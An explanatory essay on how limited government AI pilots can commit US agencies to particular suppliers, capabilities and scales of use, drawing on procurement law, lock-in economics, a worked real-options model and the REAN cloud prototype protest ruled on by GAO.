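# How small AI pilot deployments lock governments into larger commitments

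## What a government AI pilot is and what it can commit a government to

A government AI pilot is a deployment limited in time, users or tasks and meant to inform a later decision on wider use. Running the pilot can effectively commit the government to wider use before anyone has made that decision.

The *AI Guide for Government*, published by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's buying, recommends small internal prototypes because they let senior leaders see a system's value before committing resources to it. US federal agencies outside the military and intelligence services listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. Nearly 60% of those with a reported stage of development were pilots or had not yet reached deployment, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Most of the decisions these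 trials are meant to inform have therefore not yet been made.

### From experiment to program of record

A US military system that gets from an idea to an established place in the budget usually goes through five stages: experiment, pilot, prototype agreement, production contract and program of record. GSA's sequence for civilian agencies has three: internal prototype, pilot and production.

In an experiment, a few staff try a system on one piece of a problem, often with no supplier involved. It mainly takes staff time, and a supervisor can normally approve it. The supervisor's support matters, and several federal technologists who had taken projects beyond the pilot stage told Brookings how important it was to have explicit room to experiment. Military experiments may soon play a larger role. Under the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War (the administration's new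 name for the Defense Department), experiments and demonstrations are to replace the Analysis of Alternatives, a study that compares different ways of meeting a need before a programme starts. Officials could still compare several products in a demonstration, but if they try only one, they will learn whether it works and very little about the alternatives.

In a pilot, people use an AI system for their real work. The office that wants the system usually decides to run the pilot and pays for it with money it already controls. For civilian agencies, the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a pilot as a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity", and a fully deployed use as one that an agency actively authorises or uses in support of its work. The definition of a pilot includes no end date, no cap on users and no duty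 to decide anything afterwards, so a trial on live cases can fit both definitions. The label matters because agencies have to report on testing, impact assessment and independent review only for fully deployed uses that they rate as high-impact.

GSA advises agencies that are satisfied with a pilot to turn its main findings into the procurement requirement, the document on which suppliers bid. This is sensible, since the agency now knows more about what it needs. It is also one of the first points at which a pilot starts to shape the purchase, because officials who have worked with one product for six months will tend to write a requirement that resembles it.

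A prototype agreement is a contract to build or adapt a system and show that it works before any large-scale purchase. The Defense Department often writes these as other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are flexible agreements outside the standard federal procurement rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype project can be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". The department can therefore pay for a military pilot as a prototype project.

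The head of a military department, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology) and various other officials can start such a project. Projects with a higher expected cost, counting all options, need higher-level approval. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting office (or the director, at the Defense Innovation Unit and two other agencies) must find in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the decision generally moves up to the senior procurement executive, who must find the agreement essential to critical national security objectives, and the congressional defence committees must have 30 days' notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the department committed $62.9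 billion through OTAs for prototypes and production in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, including $56.3 billion for prototypes.

The next stage is the production contract, a purchase at scale. If it goes to the maker of a successful prototype, it is a follow-on production award, which the law allows without a new competition under certain conditions. The U.S. Code describes its purpose as "continued or expanded use" of the prototype's results. If the award is expected to exceed $100 million, a senior acquisition official must again make a written finding of need, but this time the official notifies the committees when making the award, with no waiting period.

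News reports at this stage generally cite the contract ceiling, the most an agency may spend under the contract, which can be a poor guide to what the agency has bought. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. GAO found that by April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion to the effort and had cut back both the programme and the value of the award.

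A program of record is a defence programme with its own line in the multi-year budget plan, which projects money and staff five years ahead and the shape of the forces eight years ahead (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes the last step as a jump from yearly purchases in the tens of millions of dollars to multi-year funding of $100 million or more. This step also involves different decision-makers. A military command can vouch for a system and pay for limited use of it, but it rarely controls the long-term budget. Program offices, service headquarters and Congress control that budget, and each can refuse.

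Brian Katz, who wrote the essay, works for a defence technology company and complains that too many good systems get stuck before this last step. His employer would gain if the step were easier, so his view should be treated with some caution. Still, it counts against any claim that a pilot leads naturally to permanent funding. Among the obstacles he lists, new firms must compete against the sunk costs and established supporters of older programmes. Once a new system had its own budget line, its own sunk costs and supporters would presumably start to protect it.

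Real systems do not always follow the sequence. Two of the 18 weapon efforts that GAO examined, both satellite programmes, plan to deliver working equipment under prototype agreements, without a production contract. They plan to have more than 100 satellites in orbit by 2026. In such cases, there is no production decision to show whether the government has committed itself.

The Pentagon is also changing who has authority over acquisition. According to Lopez's *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026), the acquisition chain is to run directly from the programme manager to a "portfolio acquisition executive", the single accountable official for a group of programmes. According to AFACPO's notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the Air Force has delegated milestone decisions, the formal approvals that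 let a programme enter its next phase, to these executives from July 2026, with some exceptions. The department's strategy also gives them more power to move money. These changes should make it easier to find out who decided to expand a system, but they may make it harder to find anyone outside the programme who had to agree.

### Commitment to a supplier, to a capability and to a scale of use

A pilot can commit a government in different ways. It can tie the government to the company that supplies the system. It can leave the government unable to manage without such a system, whoever supplies it. It can also bind the government to a certain scale or type of use, such as a promised number of users or a task more sensitive than the one in the pilot.

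An invented example helps to keep these apart. Suppose an agency lets 50 analysts use a document-summarising tool for six months.

In one version of the story, the supplier connects the tool to the agency's archive and stores every summary, tag and correction in a format that only the supplier's software can read. The analysts still read the original documents and could stop using the tool at once without falling behind, and the number of users stays at 50. But if the agency wants to keep getting summaries, switching to another company would take a year of rebuilding, so its only commitment is to the supplier.

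Now suppose the tool uses open formats and four companies could replace it within a week. During the trial, however, managers double each analyst's caseload and leave eight vacancies unfilled. The agency can still change supplier whenever it likes, but it has committed itself to the capability because it no longer has enough staff to go back to reading everything by hand.

In a third version, the tool is easy to replace and the 50 analysts could manage without it, but halfway through the trial the agency's director promises the legislature that all 2,000 analysts will have summaries by spring, and wins a budget based on that promise. Nobody depends on the tool yet, but the agency has committed itself to a scale of use that the trial was supposed to help it choose. The agency could similarly commit itself to a type of use by agreeing to let another department use the summaries to decide which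 complaints to investigate.

The three versions of the story need different remedies. Open formats and a second supplier would solve the problem in the first version. They would not help in the second, where the agency needs trained readers. In the third, the agency needs a director who will wait for the results.

Federal data weakly suggest that suppliers matter more as systems mature. Brookings found that in-house and contracted development are roughly even among AI uses that agencies have yet to deploy, while contractors had a part in 72% of the fully deployed ones. These figures compare different projects at one point in time rather than following the same projects over time. Brookings offers two possible explanations. Agencies may have recently become better at building their own tools, or they may struggle to scale up what they build without outside help. Most 2025 entries also gave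 no details of who developed the system.

### What makes a commitment hard to leave

Path dependence is a broad term for how earlier choices change the cost or likelihood of later ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, draws on Paul Pierson's work to explain where it comes from. A technology often becomes entrenched less because it is better than because people have coordinated around it, spent money on it, and built routines and rules to suit it. Small accidents of timing can matter too. These possible causes come from research on institutions and technology in general, so each needs its own evidence before anyone applies it to government AI.

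The first two versions of the example illustrate two forms of dependence. Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because changing supplier would cost too much or take too long. Capability lock-in is dependence on having an AI system do a task at all, whoever supplies it. Both are matters of degree, measured by the exit cost, which is the money, time and function an agency would lose by dropping or replacing the system. The higher the exit cost, the more an agency should want to know before it commits to a system, and economists have formal models of how such costs affect the value of waiting.

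People often confuse exit cost with sunk cost, which is money already spent that can't be recovered whatever they decide next. Say the agency paid $400,000 to connect the summarising tool to its archive. That money is gone whether or not the agency keeps the tool, so it is no reason to keep it. If connecting a rival product would cost another $400,000, that second sum is an exit cost, and officials are right to count it. The same work can involve both kinds of cost, which is probably why "we've already invested so much" can sound like a better argument than it is.

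### Growth by decision and growth by drift

A pilot is meant to lead to expansion if the results are good. GSA's guide describes how an agency can expand deliberately. The agency measures the pilot against indicators it has defined and quantified, decides whether it wants a longer-term solution, and then works out which part of the organisation will own the system, how to roll it out and when the need for it will end. If the director of the invented agency reads the results, hears the case against expanding and approves 500 users, the agency has deliberately made a larger commitment, and a named person is responsible for it even if it turns out to be a mistake.

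Scope creep is growth in a system's tasks, users or authority beyond what was first approved, without a fresh decision. Suppose an analyst shares the summarising tool with a colleague in the next team, and that team starts to summarise complaints from the public, which are full of personal details. The supplier then adds a ranking feature, and staff begin to open the top-ranked files first. A year later the tool has 400 users and influences whose complaint gets an answer. Each step may have been reasonable, and the tool may work well, but control has failed because no one with the authority to approve the changes ever reviewed them or had the chance to refuse. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has grown for years. Telling whether such growth was deliberate or creep requires a record of who approved each step and what they knew.

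If the agency lets its human readers go before the director signs the approval for the 400 users, the director has little real choice left. CNAS's Katz wants Congress to attach mandatory "scale, defer, or sunset" decisions to the money that carries a system from production into the long-term budget. Such a rule would force someone to decide, but that is only useful while the agency can still realistically shut the system down.

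Very little that a pilot commits a government to is strictly irreversible. Governments can and sometimes do stop paying, cancel programmes and go back to older methods. GAO reports that the Army cancelled a self-propelled howitzer in 2023 after its prototype gun could not withstand repeated firing. Jedlička recounts that even American railways eventually gave up more than twenty incompatible track gauges for a common one. When officials call an AI system irreversible, they nearly always mean that leaving would cost too much or take too long. Time can be a tighter constraint than money. An agency that needs 18 months to rehire and train its readers, and cannot let the work lapse for a week, has to keep a tool of this kind for 18 months however large its budget. The exceptions are mostly things done with a system while it runs, such as releasing confidential records or acting on a wrong summary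 in a way that gets someone killed. Switching the system off does not undo them.

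## When a trial keeps choices open and when it closes them

An agency can act on what it learns from a pilot only if it can still afford to stop once it has learned enough. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly with examples such as typewriters and video recorders.

### How early adopters narrow the choices of later ones

The best-known model of lock-in is in the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), though he had already worked it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Each adopter chooses whichever technology is worth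 more to them when they arrive and keeps it.

Take an adopter who prefers B. With no other users, A would be worth *a* to this adopter and B would be worth *b*, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds *s* to its value. If *n_A* people have already chosen A and *n_B* have chosen B, the adopter compares *a + s·n_A* with *b + s·n_B*, and picks A once

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s.

People who prefer B will choose A once A's lead exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by the benefit of each extra user. A matching condition determines when people who prefer A will choose B.

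Suppose the offices of a large department are choosing between two AI transcription tools. An office that prefers B rates it 5 points above A, but each earlier adoption of a tool adds 2 points to its rating. Once A is three offices ahead, its 6-point advantage from adoption outweighs the preference for B, so even the offices that like B better will choose A, and every later choice widens the gap. If the offices that prefer A feel equally strongly, each tool starts with an even chance of taking over the department. But if one office has already adopted A in a pilot, A's chance rises to two in three, and with two such offices it rises to five in six. The pilots have this effect even if nobody learns from them which tool is better.

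In the model, the worse technology can win even when everyone chooses sensibly, and an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not have predicted the winner. A small subsidy might change the outcome early on, but once one technology has locked in, the same subsidy has no effect because the gap it would have to close keeps growing.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Arthur's adopters cannot wait, they ignore how many others will follow, and nobody owns or sets a price for either technology. An agency running a pilot can wait, can ask how many offices will eventually need the tool, and buys from companies that compete on price. The results also assume that a technology becomes more useful as more people use it. Arthur notes that if this benefit levels off, both technologies can survive. A transcription tool that runs separately in each office may become only slightly more useful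 as other offices adopt it, whereas one that feeds a shared archive could become much more useful.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how something like this could have happened with the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers built it around QWERTY. David identifies three conditions that mattered: machines and typists' skills had to match, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and people could not easily unlearn what they had practised.

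Building a different keyboard became cheaper for manufacturers over time, while retraining typists became more expensive as their number grew, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Similarly, an agency might be able to replace a software model in an afternoon but need months to change how its staff work. Officials who counted only the technical cost of switching would then greatly underestimate the total.

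*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies the argument to political institutions. It defines path dependence as a process in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because leaving gets harder. Pierson takes four causes from Arthur's work: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. All four could plausibly arise in a pilot. An agency might pay once for a security review, analysts might get better at using the tool, neighbouring teams might adopt the same format, and a manager who expects the tool to become standard might stop asking about alternatives.

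Pierson adds that this is different from sunk cost, because past investments in skills and relationships may still be producing benefits that a new system would need years to match.

He thinks politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are. A public body's performance is often hard to judge, few rivals could take over its work, politicians have short time horizons, and the rules usually favour whatever is already in place. Most of his evidence concerns parties, associations and laws that have lasted for decades, so it gives little indication of how much can become fixed during a six-month trial.

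### When lock-in is actually a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of this literature. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices last, but they object to concluding that a choice was a mistake because it lasted. A choice may last because it was fine, or turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a failure only if it is "remediable", meaning that a better alternative was known or knowable at the time and adopting it would have been worthwhile.

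Say the agency with the document-summarising tool finds after two years that a rival product makes half as many errors. If the rival did not exist when the agency chose, officials may regret the choice, but they didn't choose badly. If switching now would cost more than the errors do, the agency should keep its current tool, just as a firm may sensibly run old machinery until it wears out. The agency has failed if officials ignored results for the rival that were available at the start, or if switching now would more than pay for itself and the agency doesn't switch.

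This is a good standard, and many complaints about lock-in do not meet it. It is a little harder to apply to pilots, because what officials know depends on what they chose to test. If they tested one product when they could have tested two for slightly more money, it is a weak defence to say they had no way of knowing.

Liebowitz and Margolis also think that markets correct most avoidable mistakes. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they revisit a payoff table that Arthur had used. The first person to adopt A gets 10 and the first to adopt B gets 4, so everyone starts with A. After 100 adoptions, A would be worth 20 and B 34, and the market appears to be stuck with the wrong one. But if someone owns B, the owner can pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Adopters who can see the whole table and expect a large market would choose B without being paid.

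Their favourite case is the video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax machines in April 1975, and rival VHS recorders reached American shops only in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, largely because its tapes ran longer. So a two-year head start was not enough to lock buyers in, even though people with the same format could swap tapes. They also report that August Dvorak, who designed the keyboard said to be better than QWERTY, supervised the US Navy study that appeared to prove it. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, likewise finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the problems of their time. David's account of how the costs moved may still be right, but his example is poor evidence that the world ended up with the wrong keyboard.

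This reassurance may not fully carry over to government. Offering an agency a nearly free trial looks much like paying early adopters. In the table, the owner of B can afford to pay more because B will eventually create more value. But a supplier of government software might be able to afford a generous offer because it expects to raise prices once the agency is dependent. In that case, the most generous offer may not come from the supplier with the best product.

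Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about choices made outside markets. They point out that nobody can get rich from a better legal rule in quite the way they can from a better machine, and they concede that poor arrangements may last much longer there. Pierson's reply to them makes the same point more forcefully. An agency buying AI is somewhere in between, because it buys from competing firms but an official who replaces a mediocre system usually keeps none of the savings. On balance, the critics are right that a head start proves very little by itself, but their argument that someone will fix a bad choice seems much weaker for an agency than for a shopper.

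### Learning while change is still cheap

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harmful effects are clear, the technology has become part of so much else that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended that decision-makers prefer options they could correct later at a reasonable cost.

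A pilot is meant to get around the dilemma by teaching an agency early, with 50 users rather than 5,000, some of what it would otherwise learn late. This should sometimes work, since fifty analysts can discover within weeks that a tool invents quotations. They are much less likely to discover that people who rely on summaries for three years get worse at reading the originals, and a longer trial would give the agency more time to become dependent on the tool. Some effects also appear only at scale, such as those of every office making the same error on the same day.

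The economist Robin Cowan modelled this tension formally in 1991. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarise it, each trial of a technology reduces uncertainty about how good it is, and also gives people experience that makes it more useful the next time. A technology with less potential can therefore win because people tried it first and got good at using it. A central planner could do better than separate adopters, because the planner would consider what each trial teaches everyone else. This gives a government a reason to try several products in different offices and pool the results, though it has to stop the offices from committing to a product before it has compared them all.

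### A pilot as an option to stop

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, shows how to value keeping a choice open. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which is a right to act later without an obligation to. If the firm invests today, it gives up the chance to learn more first, and it should count that loss as part of the cost of investing. Similarly, an agency that runs a pilot before deciding pays for a trial and gets the right to stop if the results are bad, but it has to pay the exit cost to use that right.

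A simple version of the calculation is:

value of the trial = q·V_good + (1 − q)·max(V_bad, −E) − p

Here *q* is the chance that the system turns out to be good, *V_good* is the value of a good system to the agency, *V_bad* is the value of continuing to use a bad one, *E* is the exit cost, and *p* is the cost of the trial. The agency continues if the result is good. Otherwise it either continues or pays to leave, whichever loses less, and the "max" term represents this choice.

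In an invented case, with amounts in millions of dollars, *q* is 0.5, *V_good* is 60, *V_bad* is −40 and *p* is 2. If the agency commits without a trial, its expected gain is half of 60 minus half of 40, which is 10. If it runs a trial with an exit cost of 5, it can stop after a bad result and lose 5 instead of 40. The expected gain is then 30 − 2.5 − 2 = 25.5, which is 15.5 more than without a trial, because the agency can stop.

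With an exit cost of 50, the agency would rather lose 40 by carrying on than pay 50 to leave. The trial is then worth 30 − 20 − 2 = 8, which is less than the 10 from committing outright. The agency continues whatever it learns, so it has spent 2 on information it can't use. With these numbers, the trial is worth running only if the exit cost is below 36.

The exit cost matters even more when the system is unlikely to be good. If the chance of a good system is only 0.3, committing outright loses 10 on average. A trial with an exit cost of 5 is still worth 12.5, so it makes sense to try something that will probably fail. With an exit cost of 50, the same trial loses 12, and the agency should not start. Officials who defend a trial as "only a pilot" are assuming that the exit cost is low.

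The exit cost may also change during the trial. Suppose it starts at 5 and grows by 15% a month, and the agency gets its results on the day of the review.

| Month of review | Exit cost | Best response to a bad result | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Stop | 25.5 |
| 6 | 11.6 | Stop | 22.2 |
| 12 | 26.8 | Stop | 14.6 |
| 15 | 40.7 | Continue | 8.0 |
| 18 | 61.9 | Continue | 8.0 |

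The exit cost passes 40 after about 15 months. From then on, reviewers cannot justify stopping, however honest and well informed they are. They might correctly conclude that the system is bad and that the agency should keep it. The mistake was letting the exit cost grow before anyone reviewed the system. This can happen even without officials' reluctance to abandon a project they have already spent money on, which could make them continue even while stopping is still the better choice.

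The 15% monthly growth rate is only an assumption, and the date depends heavily on it. At 5% a month the exit cost would take about three and a half years to pass 40, and at 30% about eight months. The exit cost also may not grow steadily. In the summarising example, it could stay near 5 for a year and then jump in a single week when managers cancel the eight vacancies for human readers. An agency choosing a review date would need to know about such events as well as the number of months.

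The formula also treats the trial as a perfect test. With an exit cost of 5, a trial that catches only half of the bad systems and never rejects a good one is worth 16.75 instead of 25.5. That is still more than 10, so an imperfect trial can be worth having. But an agency that extends a trial to get clearer results may lose more from the rising exit cost than it gains from the extra evidence.

The calculation also leaves out partial exit. Agencies can often cut the number of users or keep a tool only for routine documents. Suppose that full exit costs 50, but the agency can scale back after a bad result and lose only 25 in total. The trial is then worth 15.5, which again beats outright commitment. A trial can therefore be worthwhile even when leaving completely is expensive.

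Exit costs can also fall during a pilot. Staff might document their data, write connections that work with several suppliers, or find that the old method still does most of the job. An agency that spends part of its pilot budget on this work could finish the trial with more freedom than it had halfway through. New products could also make the system cheaper to replace.

The most serious omission is probably harm to other people. *V_bad* covers only what the agency loses, and the agency may lose nothing when a wrong summary sends an investigator to the wrong house. If the agency would lose 40 by continuing and 50 by leaving, it will continue. If continuing also does harm to the public that we would value at 30, the full loss is 70 and the agency ought to leave. Some harms are very hard to value. For a system that could help get someone killed, setting a limit that no saving can override would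 be more sensible than arguing about what number to enter.

### How dependence changes the supplier's behaviour

The option calculation holds the quality of a bad system fixed. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give a reason to think quality could get worse as the customer becomes more dependent. They model a vendor that decides how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can penalise the vendor if there is evidence of harm.

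Monitoring takes effort, and it helps the customer only if the customer can act on the evidence, such as by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. High switching costs weaken the threat to leave, so the customer monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence, so the vendor expects smaller penalties and does less to prevent harm. The vendor still meets the visible auditability requirement, because it would lose the contract otherwise, but it goes no further. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

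In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. With high switching costs, which leave the customer with a tenth of its normal ability to recover losses, the vendor's efforts reduce that chance to 37%. If switching costs fall far enough for the customer to keep half its normal ability, the chance of harm is 27%. Adding strong independent audits to the lower switching costs reduces it to zero, because the vendor then expects penalties even if the customer isn't checking.

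Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real contracts. Their model includes only one vendor and doesn't represent change over time. It takes the switching cost as given, so it can't show how a pilot would raise that cost. They also say that lock-in makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it, because a vendor that controls the evidence can get away with doing too little even when customers could leave fairly easily. A government agency may have legal duties to monitor a system whether or not it can threaten the supplier, and such duties would weaken the effect.

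Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it would make a late review worse. In the earlier example with an exit cost of 50, suppose a less careful supplier lowers *V_bad* from −40 to −48. The agency still can't justify leaving, and the value of the trial falls from 8 to 4. The reviewers may also have less evidence if the agency has been monitoring less.

In the model, strong enough audits by someone independent of the vendor solve the problem at any switching cost, so they are useful to an agency that has little hope of switching at low cost. Burnat and Davidson warn that real audits can also become a formality. Auditors need proper access, freedom to publish and a regulator that acts on their findings. An agency will probably find it easier to get access and freedom to publish into a contract before it depends on the vendor.

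## How a prototype contract becomes a production contract without a new competition

An agency that finishes a trial can buy from the company that ran it, hold a competition open to other companies, or stop. US defence law makes the first choice procedurally much easier than the second, because a follow-on production award lets the agency stay with the same company without holding a new competition. Part of the difficulty of changing suppliers is therefore legal.

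The relevant law is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which was numbered 2371b until 2021. It covers AI software as well as satellites, drones and anything else the Defense Department might prototype. The clearest example of how it works involves cloud computing, but an AI prototype would follow the same legal path.

### Who may receive a prototype agreement

Congress wrote the prototype authority partly to bring in companies that don't usually work for the military, which the law calls nontraditional defense contractors. The department can sign a prototype OTA if at least one such company, or a nonprofit research institution, plays a significant part in the project, or if all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors. An established defense company can qualify without such a partner if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third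 of the cost, or if the senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

These conditions apply only to the prototype. Since December 2023 the U.S. Code has explicitly exempted follow-on production awards from them. A large defence company could therefore qualify by giving a start-up a significant role in the prototype and then carry out the production contract without the start-up.

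Most software trials would probably fall well below the $100 million at which a prototype needs a special written finding. The thresholds also apply separately to the prototype and the production award, so a $90 million prototype followed by a $90 million production award would need no special finding at either stage, although the department would be spending $180 million with one supplier. GAO has the right to examine the participants' records when an agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million, with exceptions for companies that have not recently accepted such audits. The head of the contracting office can also waive the right after explaining the reason to Congress and GAO.

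### The two conditions for skipping a second competition

The department can make a follow-on production award without a new competition only if it used competitive procedures to select the participants in the prototype agreement and those participants "successfully completed the prototype project provided for in the transaction".

The section defines six terms, including "small business" and "prototype project", but does not define "competitive procedures" or "successfully completed". It does not require an independent test, a comparison with a rival product or a performance target that officials set in advance. The office that wants the product may well also decide whether the prototype succeeded.

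The production award can also exceed the prototype award by any amount, so a trial in one command could lead to a purchase for the whole department.

A neighbouring provision of the U.S. Code, *Contract authority for development and demonstration of initial or additional prototype units*, is much stricter than section 4022. It allows certain competitively awarded contracts to include an option for more units of whatever the supplier has developed, but only the "minimal amount" needed to keep deliveries going while the agency holds a competition for the next contract. Under section 4022, the agency can award the next contract without that competition.

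Section 4022 says a follow-on contract "may" go to the participants without competition, so the agency can still invite other bids or buy nothing.

### How a $2.4 million prototype led to a $950 million agreement

In January 2017 an incident damaged some of the servers that supported US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves troops and supplies around the world. Its commander set up a team to look at moving the command's software to the cloud. Much of the software was too old to move automatically, and the team could not find a working solution elsewhere in the Defense Department, so it turned to the Defense Innovation Unit, then called DIUx. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling on Oracle's challenge to the resulting award, describes what happened next.

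DIUx agreed to help if TRANSCOM paid and if the search also covered similar problems elsewhere in the department. It combined the needs of TRANSCOM and two other offices into one announcement, which it posted on its website for 12 days in March 2017. The announcement described an ideal product with mapping services and data analytics, neither of which TRANSCOM wanted. DIUx also asked for software that would run in a government cloud or on the department's own premises, while TRANSCOM wanted a commercial cloud hosted elsewhere.

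Twenty-one companies sent in short proposals. Officials judged each proposal against the announcement, without comparing it to the others. They invited five companies to give demonstrations, and one dropped out. They then asked two companies for full proposals, including REAN Cloud, a Virginia company. REAN's technical proposal arrived three days after the deadline and its prices three weeks after that, but the Army, which handled the contracting, accepted both.

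On 23 May the Army and REAN signed a six-month prototype agreement to move up to six applications to an unclassified commercial cloud. In August the Army added work on moving "enclaves" (self-contained groups of systems) and nearly quadrupled the agreement's value. TRANSCOM concluded in November that REAN had done what the prototype required, although the enclave work was unfinished. About a week later, officials met with REAN to draft the production agreement.

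| Date | Event | Amount | Compared with the first agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Prototype agreement | $2,426,799 | 1 |
| 29 August 2017 | Prototype after expansion | $8,993,082 | 3.7 times |
| 11 December 2017 | Government's own estimate of production cost | $116,765,808 | 48 times |
| 1 February 2018 | Ceiling of the production agreement | $950,000,000 | 391 times |
| 2 February 2018 | First production order | $14,121,976 | 5.8 times |
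| 6 March 2018 | New limit on total orders | $65,000,000 | 27 times |

The $950 million ceiling was about eight times the government's own estimate, partly because any part of the Defense Department could place orders through the Army's contracting office. The government had not promised to spend that much, but the whole department could now buy from REAN without another competition. The first order included classified systems, which TRANSCOM had not considered moving when it helped write the announcement. The public notice of the award gave its value as $950,000 instead of $950 million.

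Oracle, a much larger software and cloud company that had not answered the announcement, filed a protest on 20 February. Two days later, senior Pentagon officials paused new orders. In March they told DIUx to have the agreement's ceiling cut to $65 million and its work limited to TRANSCOM, and the Army told REAN that it would not place orders beyond those limits. According to GAO's *Press Statement on Bid Protest filed by Oracle* (2018), the agreement's stated value was still $950 million when GAO ruled on 31 May.

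So people with authority could still cut the project back sharply, and did within weeks. But they acted only after a rival complained, three months after TRANSCOM had decided the prototype was good enough. It is hard to tell who would have objected if Oracle hadn't noticed the award.

### Why GAO ruled against the Army

GAO normally does not review OTA awards, because the law does not treat them as procurement contracts, but it does review whether an agency had the authority to use an OTA. The Army argued that Oracle had no right to protest because it had never competed. GAO disagreed, because the announcement differed so much from the job TRANSCOM wanted, and gave so little warning of a production award, that Oracle could reasonably say it would have competed if it had known.

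Oracle also argued that moving software to the cloud was an ordinary commercial service, so the project was not a prototype. GAO rejected this. Under the department's guide, a pilot or a new military use of commercial technology counted as a prototype, and neither side could name a part of the department that had successfully done the same thing. This matters for AI because a company can sell the same model to thousands of businesses and still supply it to the military as a prototype.

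The Army lost on two other points. First, REAN's prototype agreement did not mention production, and the law at the time allowed a follow-on award without competition only if the prototype "transaction" provided for one. The Army pointed instead to DIUx's June 2016 general invitation to companies, which listed "possible follow-on production" among the benefits of taking part. GAO replied that a transaction is the agreement two parties sign, not an invitation. An official had testified that the Army did not plan for production at the prototype stage because it was "too early in the process".

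The second point was that REAN had not finished the prototype. The Army argued that the original work was complete and that the production agreement covered only what REAN had successfully demonstrated. But the Army also maintained that it had properly added the enclave work to the prototype. GAO found these positions inconsistent, because the prototype was incomplete if it included the enclaves, and otherwise the Army had no authority to add them.

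The Army's decision to expand the prototype in August therefore made the production award unlawful on this second ground. If it had kept the agreement to six applications, or signed a separate one for the enclaves, it would have had a completed project by November. An official could satisfy the law by keeping the prototype small and finishing it quickly, but the department would then learn less from the trial before making the larger purchase.

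GAO recommended that the Army end the production agreement. If the Army still wanted the services, it could hold a competition, formally justify buying from one company, or check whether it could meet the conditions for an OTA after all.

### How Congress has changed the rules since

At the time of the REAN award, the law's spending thresholds referred only to prototypes. In August 2018, less than three months after the ruling, Congress extended them to follow-on production awards. In December 2022, the fiscal 2023 defence authorisation act gave production awards their own rule. It was stricter for awards between $100 million and $500 million, which officials now had to report to Congress and find essential to critical national security objectives. The rule was looser above $500 million, since the department now had to notify Congress only when it made the award, not 30 days before.

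The same act also lets the department make a follow-on award without competition "even if explicit notification was not listed within the request for proposal". A company that stays out of a prototype competition because nobody mentioned production can no longer cite the missing notice to challenge a follow-on award the way Oracle did.

This did not quite overturn GAO's first ground, that the signed agreement, like the request for proposals, did not provide for production. Congress came closer in the fiscal 2025 act. Under the current U.S. Code, a prototype agreement may provide for a follow-on award, or the department may make "one or more separate awards" with respect to that agreement. This most naturally means that the prototype agreement no longer has to provide for production. But for awards above $100 million, an official must still make a finding about the earlier transaction "that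 provided for the award" of the follow-on, which suggests the opposite. GAO or a court may have to decide which reading is right.

The second ground has held up better. Congress has made an exception for consortia (groups of companies and universities that work under one agreement), so that one member's finished project can go into production while other projects continue. But REAN worked alone, so its unfinished enclave work would probably still block the award.

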